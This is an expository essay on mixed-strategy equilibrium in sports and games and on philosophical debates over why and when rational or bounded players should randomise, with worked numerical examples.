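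Anderson and colleagues tried to address this by testing their strategies against 500 random variations of the estimated probabilities. But these variations were centred on the original estimates, so a serve that luck made look four points better than it was would still look about four points better on average. The check shows that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn the result, but it doesn't remove the bias. A better check would choose the serves using half the matches and measure the gain in the other half, as Batzilis and colleagues did for the Facebook rock-paper-scissors players.

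The gains in the table average about 7 percentage points for the four pairings with the most data and 12 for the six with the least, as we would expect if estimation error accounted for part of the gains.

The evidence against equilibrium also depends heavily on whether the analysis allows for muscle memory. Anderson and colleagues rejected equal chances of winning the point for nine of the ten pairings when they allowed for it, but for only two when they did not. Yet for eight of the ten pairings, they found no significant evidence that earlier serve directions affected the chance of either landing a serve or winning the rally. They suggest that receivers may adjust their positions and so cancel out the effect.

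The study makes a good case that leading servers could do better, particularly since it found gains for all 99 combinations of players and court surfaces it examined. The size of those gains is much less certain. Anderson and colleagues call for experiments on court to test whether the calculated strategies work.

### Pressure, effort and enjoyment

Some apparent mistakes may make sense in the context of the whole match. *Minimax Under Pressure* studied ten of the best servers of 2010–2015 and compared points played under pressure, when the server was close to losing the game or in a tie-break, with the rest. Players chose different serves under pressure, and some directions won more often than others. When the researchers combined all the points, as earlier studies had, the differences were no longer significant.

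In the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe served to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time from one side of the court, but only 20 per cent of the time at 30–40, when he was one point from losing the game. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving towards his backhand side before McEnroe served.

Saving a good serve for important points may still be the right choice if receivers get better at returning it the more often they see it. *Minimax Under Pressure* acknowledges this possibility, so its results are evidence against equilibrium play in each point taken separately, but not necessarily over the whole match. The study also combined matches against different opponents, which can create unequal win rates, just as combining penalties against different goalkeepers can.

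Effort can matter as much as direction. Points won in a lost game don't add to the match score, so a tired tennis player who is 0–40 down may do better by saving energy for the next game. Yoshizawa, Kawamoto and Takeshita (2026) studied 226,795 games played by 178 professionals in *Rules create unequal rewards*. They compared two women who each won 39 per cent of points when receiving. One won 30 per cent of her receiving games and the other won 22 per cent, because the first won more of her points when level or ahead.

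The most successful players came closest to the best possible pattern, which includes winning fewer points when far behind. Yoshizawa and colleagues interpret this as careful use of effort. Part of the pattern could instead arise because players are more often ahead against weak opponents and behind against strong ones. If effort is limited, though, a player can lose more points than necessary at some scores and still be playing well.

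Players may also want something besides winning. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, estimated that 119 of 151 professionals valued winning a point through a rally more than winning it with the serve alone. They therefore served more cautiously than was best for winning. Serving to maximise their chance of winning would raise it by about 0.4 percentage points per point on serve and 2.4 per match, worth about $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

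Dupuy's model assumes that players choose perfectly given what they value, so a player who wrongly believed that safe serves win more points would appear in the model to prefer rallies. Whatever the reason players serve cautiously, the estimated loss of 0.4 points per hundred is far smaller than the 12 points per hundred that Nadal would need to gain to match Anderson and colleagues' estimate.

### Baseball and American football

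Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, had enough data to detect small errors. They analysed 3,110,429 pitches from five seasons of Major League Baseball and 127,885 plays from five seasons of the National Football League. They compared fastballs with slower or curving pitches in baseball, and runs with passes in football.

| | Baseball | American football |
|---|---|---|
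| Choice that did worse | Fastballs | Runs |
| Suggested change | 10 percentage points fewer fastballs | Passes on 70% of plays instead of 56% |
| Estimated gain if opponents do not adjust | About 15 runs per season | About 10 points per season |
| Serial dependence | A fastball is 4 percentage points less likely after a fastball | A pass is 10 percentage points less likely after a pass |
| Estimated value to an opponent who notices | 10–15 runs per season | About 1 point per game |

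Kovash and Levitt measured batters' success by OPS, a statistic that gives more credit for hits that take the batter further round the bases. OPS averaged 0.753 when a turn at bat ended with a fastball and 0.620 when it ended with another pitch. Some of that difference is because pitchers throw more fastballs when the batter already has the advantage. But batters still did better against fastballs when Kovash and Levitt compared pitches by the same pitcher to the same batter with the same number of balls and strikes.

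Even that comparison is imperfect, because a pitcher may throw more curveballs on days when his curveball is working well. The curveballs in the data would then be better than the extra ones he would throw if he cut back on fastballs. Like Kovash and Levitt, however, Vivek Bhattacharya and Greg Howard (2022) found that payoffs differed significantly between types of pitch, according to Anderson and colleagues.

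Kovash and Levitt estimated how many points a football team could expect from each position on the field, then measured how much each play improved on the average play from the same position. Passes gained 0.075 points more than runs, even though they led to more turnovers, in which the other team gets the ball. In equilibrium, passes and runs should gain the same. Defences were therefore guarding too little against the pass, and offences were not passing enough to take full advantage.

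Kovash and Levitt estimated that correcting both kinds of error could add as many as two wins a season for a baseball team and more than half a win for a football team. They describe the gains from changing the proportions as upper limits, because batters would start to expect fewer fastballs and defences would prepare for more passes.

Kovash and Levitt's estimates of the effect of serial dependence look too high. In football, they assume that a defence concedes half the usual 4.5 yards if it is sure of the coming play and 50 per cent more than usual if it is sure of the wrong one, with the gain changing steadily in between. A team that passes half the time overall, but ten percentage points less often after a pass than after a run, passes about 45 per cent of the time after a pass and 55 per cent after a run. A defence that adjusted to this would concede about 4.3 yards on the likelier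 play and 4.7 on the other. The average gain would fall by about 0.02 yards per play, or 1.4 yards over 60 plays, compared with the 10.8 yards that Kovash and Levitt calculate. Using their own conversion from yards to points, the team would lose about an eighth of a point per game.

The baseball estimate has the same weakness, because a batter who expects fewer fastballs will do better against other pitches but worse against the remaining fastballs. In both sports, as in Pursue-Evade, the gain is small because it depends on one player's departure from equilibrium multiplied by the other's.

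Football teams were especially likely to switch the type of play after a failure. They were 14.5 percentage points less likely to repeat a type of play if the last play was among the least successful third, compared with 2.5 points if it was among the most successful third. Rock-paper-scissors players also tend to change after a loss. *Minimax on the gridiron* later examined how serial dependence affects the outcomes of plays, which is a more direct way to measure its effect than assuming how much a defence would gain from a better guess.

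### Whether athletes beat equilibrium play

These studies estimate how much a best responder could gain. They cannot show whether athletes who rely on intuition already earn more than equilibrium players would, because nobody knows what an equilibrium player would earn in the same position.

In Walker and Wooders's example, suppose again that the receiver leans left 60 per cent of the time, so that the server wins 66.4 per cent of points on the left and 63.4 per cent on the right. An equilibrium server serves left 8 times in 15 and wins 65 per cent. A server who instinctively serves left 70 per cent of the time does better, winning 65.5 per cent, and one who serves left only 40 per cent of the time does worse, winning 64.6 per cent. A researcher who sees only their serves and results cannot tell which server does better than equilibrium play, because that requires knowing the equilibrium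 proportion, which depends on the unobserved payoffs in the table.

In this two-direction game, an equilibrium server's win rate is a weighted average of the rates for left and right, so it must lie between them. The two rates here are 66.4% and 63.4%, so an actual server who uses both directions cannot be more than three percentage points above or below equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors the value of the game is known, so researchers could directly measure the experienced Facebook players' small profit over equilibrium play.

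## What rationality requires of players who cannot compute an equilibrium

Neither tennis players nor researchers know the payoffs of different serves well enough to calculate the equilibrium proportions. It would be odd to call the players irrational for not playing a strategy that nobody can find. But philosophers disagree about how far people's limits should affect theories of what they ought to do, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. Game theorists have also had trouble explaining why a rational player should follow the equilibrium even in matching pennies, where anyone can work it out.

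### Why toss a coin when every action pays the same?

Suppose a Matcher is sure that the Mismatcher will toss a coin. Heads, tails and every mixture of the two then earn the Matcher zero on average, so the Matcher has no reason to prefer tossing a coin to always playing heads. Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* concludes more generally that if a mixed strategy is rational, so are every action it might select and every other mixture of those actions.

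The usual answer is that the coin is safe because it guarantees zero on average against anyone. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, replies that standard decision theory places no separate value on safety, only on what earns the most on average given the player's beliefs. A Matcher who is sure that the opponent is tossing a coin has nothing to guard against. The coin helps only if the opponent may be able to predict the Matcher. Zollman's example is the poker player Annie Duke, who found that whenever she changed her play against Erik Seidel, he adapted faster. She switched to a strategy that reduced his advantage as far as possible, and beat him. One win is little evidence for the strategy, but her reasoning was sound if she was right about who learned faster.

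Duke needed Seidel to be uncertain about her next move, but she could know it herself. John Harsanyi built on that difference in 1973. Suppose that in every round of matching pennies each player privately receives a small bonus for playing heads, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and is never larger than 0.1 of a stake. Each player can play heads when the bonus is positive and tails when it is negative. Both then have a definite reason for every choice, yet each sees the other play heads half the time. As the bonuses shrink to nothing, the game becomes ordinary matching pennies. This is called purification, and it also works if the bonuses tend to favour heads, as in a version that Zollman studies. If they are spread evenly from −0.1 to +0.2, the Matcher plays heads about 51 per cent of the time and the Mismatcher about 49 per cent, and both rates approach one half as the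 bonuses shrink.

In poker, the cards can provide the randomness, as Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed in 1949. In Zollman's simplified version of their game, the bettor holds a hidden number between 0 and 1, the opponent's number is visible, and the higher number wins. Both players put in $1, and the bettor may then bet $2. If the opponent's number is 0.5, the bettor should bet with every winning number and bluff with half of the losing ones. The bettor can do this without a coin by bluffing with every number below 0.25. Even an opponent who knows this rule can't tell a bluff from a good hand, because the number is hidden.

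Robert Aumann gave up the idea that players randomise at all. Icard (2019) reports in *Why Be Random?* that Aumann found it "difficult to accept" that serious people would base important decisions on a coin toss. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) treats a player's mixed strategy as a description of what the other players believe about that player's choice. The Matcher chooses heads or tails for whatever reason, and "half and half" is the Mismatcher's estimate of how likely each is. Zollman accepts this as a way of describing games but points out that the Matcher can no longer use the mixed strategy to decide what to do.

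Ariel Rubinstein objected in 1991 that purification makes choices depend on private factors that the model leaves out. In the same essay, he discussed another reading, which treats a mixed strategy as the shares of a large population that play each action, so each person may always play the same one. John Nash had suggested this reading in 1950. In a passage quoted in *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, he wrote that players need not understand the whole game or reason in complex ways, as long as they gather experience of how well each action does.

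These answers are harder to apply when the same two people play many rounds. If half of a population always plays heads and the other half always plays tails, a stranger cannot predict a player's first move but can predict all the later ones. Purification requires the bonuses to change unpredictably from round to round, since a lasting preference for heads would soon show. Aumann's reading requires the opponent to still think heads and tails equally likely after studying every earlier round. A player therefore does not need a coin but still has to keep this particular opponent from predicting the next move, which most people in the experiments failed to do.

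### The exchange of 1982

A player facing a predictable opponent has a reason not to mix. Kadane and Larkey (1982) made this the basis of a general theory of play in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. They assumed that a rational person expresses uncertainty as personal probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under those probabilities. Since an opponent's next move is uncertain, a rational player should estimate how likely this opponent is to make each move and best respond to that estimate, whether or not the result is part of an equilibrium.

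Spohn, in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, takes the same view, treating other people's behaviour as part of the outside world, like the weather. On this view, as Icard notes, a player who thinks an opponent is even slightly more likely to play rock than paper or scissors should play paper every time. Kadane and Larkey also concluded that whether a game is zero-sum matters less than game theorists suppose, and whether it is repeated matters more. In a repeated game, past rounds provide evidence about the opponent that a single-round game lacks.

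In a reply in the same journal, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Harsanyi objected that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. For example, a Matcher who expects heads should ask whether a sensible Mismatcher would keep playing heads once the Matcher had noticed. Harsanyi added that even when players do not expect complete rationality, a theory of ideal play can help them form reasonable expectations.

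How much this information rules out depends on the game. In matching pennies it rules out nothing. The Matcher can play heads because she expects the Mismatcher to play heads. She can expect that because she thinks he expects tails from her, and she may think he expects tails because he thinks she expects tails from him. He can think she expects tails because she thinks he expects heads from her, which brings the chain back to its start. At every step, each player best responds to a belief and believes that the other does too. Game theorists call actions that can be justified this way rationalizable. *On the Decision-Theoretic Account of Game Theory with Subjective Probabilities* (Liu and Xiong, 2017) uses the idea to support an approach like Kadane and Larkey's. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with feather, by contrast, no belief makes feather a best response, so a player who knows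 that the opponent is rational can rule it out.

To get from rationality to equilibrium, Harsanyi needs the stronger premise that there is one correct theory of rational play, that it recommends a particular strategy to each player, and that both players know it. Those strategies must then form an equilibrium, because otherwise a player who knew the theory could gain by departing from it. In matching pennies, the theory would have to recommend that both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. The argument is valid, but Kadane and Larkey have no reason to grant that such a theory exists or that an opponent follows it. In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), they complained that researchers often confuse claims about how people should play with claims about how they do play.

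Kadane and Larkey have the better case when the opponents are the people in the experiments. Equilibrium theory predicted fairly well how often many players chose each action on average, but it predicted the order of their choices poorly, and an opponent needs to predict the next choice. However, Kadane and Larkey's advice is only as good as the player's beliefs about the opponent. Some students playing Pursue-Evade against a mildly biased computer favoured the wrong action, and would have earned more by ignoring the bias.

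Choosing a strategy against an equally rational opponent is hard because, as Sugden (1991) describes, each player has to treat the other's choice as a fact of nature while knowing that the other is reasoning about them in the same way.

A player with no evidence about the opponent may still have reason to play maximin. *Justifying optimal play via consistency* (Brandl and Brandt, 2019) derives maximin strategies in zero-sum games from requirements for choosing consistently across games. One is that if a strategy is best in each of two games, it should still be best when the player doesn't know which game they are in. Another is that a player should never use an action if another does better whatever the opponent does. These requirements concern only the games' payoffs, so they give a player with a hundred rounds of history no reason to ignore it.

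### What the players would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger showed that two players' beliefs about each other's choices form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know these beliefs and know that the other is rational.

Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the Mismatcher believes that the Matcher will play heads with 60 per cent probability, and the Matcher knows this. She also knows that he is rational, so she expects him to play tails and, being rational, plays tails herself. But the Mismatcher knows that she expects tails and that she is rational, so he cannot believe that she will probably play heads. Any estimate other than 50 per cent fails in the same way.

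Knowing the opponent's beliefs is the hard condition to meet; Poe's schoolboy had to guess them from a face. With three or more players, knowing each other's beliefs is not enough, because two players could hold different beliefs about the third. Aumann and Brandenburger then also require that the players' beliefs derive from the same prior beliefs and that their beliefs about each other's choices be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

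### Whether rational players can learn to predict each other

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players who correctly update their beliefs during a long match will end up close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided their initial beliefs do not rule out anything that could actually happen.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 how hard that condition is to meet. Suppose the Matcher and the Mismatcher each start with a list of fixed rules that the other might be following, and each can learn to predict any rule on their list. Each player best responds to these predictions, and so also follows a fixed rule. If each player's rule were on the other's list, both would eventually predict every move. Both would then win every round, which is impossible, so at least one of them must be following a rule that isn't on the other's list. Nachbar proved similar results for a wide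 class of games.

The players could escape by tossing coins and expecting each other to do so. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, studied games in which this does not work, because the players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Suppose small private bonuses like Harsanyi's stay the same for the whole match. A rational player tosses a coin only if both actions seem equally good, and the bonuses make such ties very unlikely, so each player nearly always has one best action. If both players also predicted well, each would choose the best response to the other's actual move, but in matching pennies no two moves are best responses to each other. Foster and Young conclude that in some games perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other from past actions. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent sees the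 change in behavior and responds, which makes the prediction wrong.

These results concern players who are both trying to outguess a sophisticated opponent. They do not apply to someone who always changes after a loss, because an observer can learn that fixed habit. They also do not mean that players who cannot predict each other must lose. A low-regret algorithm earns at least close to the value of the game without a correct model of its opponent.

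### Judging the method instead of the move

If nobody can be expected to hold perfectly rational beliefs, one alternative is to judge players by how they decide. Simon called this standard procedural rationality. A chess player who carefully examines a few promising lines can be procedurally rational even if a perfect player would have found a better move.

Researchers have proposed several standards for judging a player's method. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls a simple rule ecologically rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a stricter standard, bounded optimality. An agent meets it by running the program that does best, on average, of all those its hardware can run. *Computational Rationality*, by Lewis, Howes and Singh, applies this standard to human minds. Resource rationality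 is a similar standard that judges each method by what it earns minus the mental effort it takes.

*Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games* (Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2023) illustrates the idea with two imaginary players. Lucy usually plays games in which the players' interests coincide, so she learns to look for the outcome that is good for both. Rodney usually plays games in which the players' interests conflict, so he learns to choose the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. Both then play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. Rodney defects, which earns him more whatever the other player does, though he may never notice this. Lucy cooperates, which is a mistake in this game but follows from a method that saves her effort and usually works.

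To test this, Callaway and colleagues had 600 people play 50 different games each, with a new opponent every time. In half of the groups, outcomes that were good for one player tended to be good for the other, while in the rest they tended to be bad for the other. Four of the games were the same for everyone, and how people played them depended on which kind of game they were used to. A model in which players make the best trade-off between payoff and effort correctly predicted the most common action in 88 per cent of games, compared with 80 per cent for a model based on levels of reasoning.

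Halpern and Pass concede that almost any strategy is optimal if one assumes suitable costs of thinking. Callaway and colleagues partly answer that worry by using the same costs for both groups, so they could not choose separate costs to explain each group's behaviour. This does not answer Gigerenzer, who rejects the idea that people optimise under constraints, or Davis, who argues in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that treating the mind as an optimal user of limited resources leaves out too many plausible models of how people think. There is also a regress, since finding the best method may be harder than finding the best move. The usual reply is that the player doesn't have to search for the best method, because experience or evolution can select methods that work.

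That reply is weaker in competitive games, where a method's success can destroy the conditions it depends on. Repeating winning moves did well against one of Zhang and colleagues' programs, which happened to be vulnerable to it, but Hagelbarger's machine would have learned to exploit the habit.

Aumann drew a related distinction in 2008 between rational rules and rational acts. He argued that people mostly follow rules that work well in the situations they usually meet, and sometimes apply them where they work badly. On this view, a player who repeats a winning move against Hagelbarger's machine may be following a good rule even though the act is a mistake. This defence weakens in a repeated game, because after a few hundred losing rounds the machine is no longer an unusual situation for that player. A good rule should include some way for the player to notice that it is failing.

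### Players who try each action once

Rubinstein (2021) argues in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* that a model in which people violate rationality is a bad model unless it also describes how they reason. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998) give an example of a model that does in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*. Their players know which actions are available but need not know the payoffs or think about their opponents. A newcomer to a large population tries each action once, each time against a randomly chosen opponent, and from then on uses whichever did best. In equilibrium, newcomers choose each action as often as the existing population does.

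In matching pennies, this leads players in both roles to choose heads half the time without calculating anything, as in the Nash equilibrium. In Pursue-Evade, it leads Row players to choose Left about 50 per cent of the time and Column players about 62 per cent, whereas in equilibrium both would choose it two-thirds of the time. Row averages about 0.69 points, slightly more than the value of the game, and Column loses correspondingly more.

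Choosing an action by trying each one once can also benefit everyone. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, two people each own two books. Each values their own books at 1 and the other person's at 3, and each decides how many to give away without any promise of a return. Keeping both books is always better for the individual, so in the only Nash equilibrium nobody gives anything and both end up with 2. But people who try each action once may happen to give a book to someone generous and conclude that giving is better. In one equilibrium among such players, 52 per cent give nothing, 28 per cent give one book and 20 per cent give both, and the average payoff is about 3.4.

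That is well above the Nash payoff, but it depends on people misreading their experience. Anyone who understood the game would keep both books and average about 4. Osborne and Rubinstein also consider players who try each action many times. These players estimate each action's payoff more accurately, so they make such lucky mistakes less often.

### When a limited player should randomise

Icard finds two situations in which a player has a reason to randomise even without an opponent to fool. The standard argument against this is that a mixture can never earn more than the best of its actions. Icard accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion in these two situations.

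Choosing at random can be rational when a player has run out of time to think. A footballer about to take a penalty may be unable to form a sensible estimate of where the goalkeeper will dive. If the best plan he has found so far is to choose a side at random, he should do that, even if more thought would have turned up something better.

The other problem is a shortage of memory, which affects even a player who thinks perfectly. Suppose you have to judge whether a coin lands heads 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time, and you can remember only your current guess. Without randomising, the best you can do is guess 99 per cent until you see a tail, then guess 90 per cent for ever. After 100 tosses you will be right about 68 per cent of the time, but after 500 you will do little better than chance, because even the 99 per cent coin will almost certainly have produced a tail. Now suppose that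 after switching to 90 per cent, you return to 99 per cent with a probability of about 3 per cent whenever you see a head. You will then be right about 77 per cent of the time, however long you continue, because the random step lets you recover from a misleading tail without counting.

The standard argument fails here because it assumes the player could carry out each plan in the mixture. A player with so little memory cannot follow any fixed plan that does as well as the random one. Icard's argument gives forgetful players a reason to randomise that Zollman's indifferent Matcher lacked. It does not imply that they should use equilibrium proportions, since the best amount of randomness depends on the task.

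### Cautious players outside constant-sum games

Ismail's game with the "trick" action showed that maximin play can be absurdly cautious, because it guards against opponents who would hurt themselves to hurt the player. *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2020) proposes a less pessimistic standard, the optimin criterion. The players imagine an informal agreement about what each will do. Each then works out the worst payoff they could get by keeping to it, assuming the other player would break it only if they gained by doing so. An agreement meets the criterion if no other agreement would raise one player's worst payoff without lowering the other's.

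| Row ↓ / Column → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 210, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 210 | 95, 95 | 105, 100 |
| C | 0, 0 | 100, 105 | 100, 100 |

In this game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose A, which pays 5 each. Any single action can leave a player with nothing, so maximin gives no guidance to a player who considers only single actions. Now suppose both agree to choose C. Column could gain 5 points by switching to B, but Row would still get 100. Column could also leave Row with nothing by switching to A, but would then get nothing too, so the criterion ignores that possibility. The same reasoning applies if Row switches, and no other agreement guarantees either player more.

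The guarantee protects Row only if Column trusts Row to keep the agreement. If Column expects Row to break it by playing B, Column can earn 210 by playing A, and a Row player who kept to the agreement after all would get nothing. Ismail argues that cautious players could agree in advance not to harm themselves in order to harm each other. But a Column player who chooses A because they expect B is trying to gain, so such a promise would not rule out that choice.

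Ismail acknowledges that the criterion coincides with maximin and Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, so it offers nothing new to players of matching pennies.

### A winning hunch

The Mismatcher in the earlier example shows heads 60 per cent of the time. The Matcher strongly feels that heads is coming but can't say why, and she plays heads every round. She averages 0.2 of a stake more per round than she would by tossing a coin. Has she outperformed rational play without being fully rational herself?

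In matching pennies, a Matcher who always plays heads against a Mismatcher who favors heads is playing a best response. She has beaten rational play only if rational play means equilibrium play whatever the opponent does, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not require that. The Mismatcher is making the mistake, since he could win every round by playing tails. The advice to toss a coin comes from maximin reasoning, which is for players who don't know what their opponent will do or fear being outguessed. Kadane and Larkey would have told her to play heads if she believed the Mismatcher was more likely to play heads.

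A more capable player can always copy a less capable one, so limits alone cannot raise the best payoff achievable against an opponent whose play is fixed. Limits can help when they change what other people do. In the book game, the exchanges would stop if everyone understood the payoffs. In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who cannot count to the last round can cooperate where players with perfect memories could not. These two games are better examples of bounded rationality beating full rationality than the Matcher's hunch is.

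Whether the hunch justifies her choice is a separate question. Two other Matchers might also play heads every round, one because she has counted the Mismatcher's past choices and the other out of habit. All three would earn the same amount. If the Mismatcher then switched to showing heads 40 per cent of the time, the player who counts would eventually notice, the one playing from habit would lose 0.2 per round indefinitely, and the one with the hunch might or might not sense the change. Winnings against one steady opponent therefore don't show whose method is better.

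If personal probabilities need only be consistent with one another, the hunch is justified as it stands, but so is playing tails on a feeling that tails is coming. That standard therefore cannot distinguish insight from superstition. *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa, 2014) argues that rationality does not require people to express all their uncertainty as probabilities. Rothe similarly argues that a player with a non-rational opponent may face genuine uncertainty, which no single set of ordinary probabilities can represent.

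A player who is unsure of the probability can work with a range of probabilities instead. Zollman discusses a rule in which the player finds each option's lowest average payoff across the range, then chooses the option for which that payoff is highest.

| Possible chance that the opponent shows heads | Worst average from heads | Worst average from tails | Coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
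| 40–70% | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | Coin toss |
| 55–65% | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | Heads |

Under this rule, the Matcher should act on her hunch only if she can rule out every probability below one half. She can seldom do that from a vague feeling, but she might from a record of past rounds. Zollman points out that a player who tosses the coin may then want to toss it again. With the wider range, for example, a player who gets tails faces a worst average of −0.4. The rule thus works only for a player who can commit to the coin's result.

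A track record can give the Matcher reason to trust a hunch she can't explain, just as it can for an instrument whose workings she doesn't understand. Suppose her hunches change from round to round and have been right in 30 of the last 50 rounds. Luck alone would produce a record at least that good about one time in ten, so she hasn't shown that she has any skill, but she can act without showing it. If her initial doubts carry as much weight as 200 earlier rounds split evenly between right and wrong, she should now estimate her accuracy at 130 out of 250, or 52 per cent. At that accuracy, following her hunches earns 0.04 per round on average. If her accuracy is really one half, she does as well on average by following them as by tossing a coin.

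The Matcher will lose on average by following her hunches only if they are right less than half the time, which could happen if the Mismatcher learns to anticipate them. She can detect this sooner if she knows why her hunches work. For example, if she wins because the Mismatcher rarely shows tails three times in a row, she can check whether he still avoids doing so. Without an explanation, she has to wait for her results to get worse. If her accuracy falls to 40 per cent and she takes 50 rounds to notice, she will lose 10 stakes on average, as much as she could expect to win in 250 rounds at 52 per cent.
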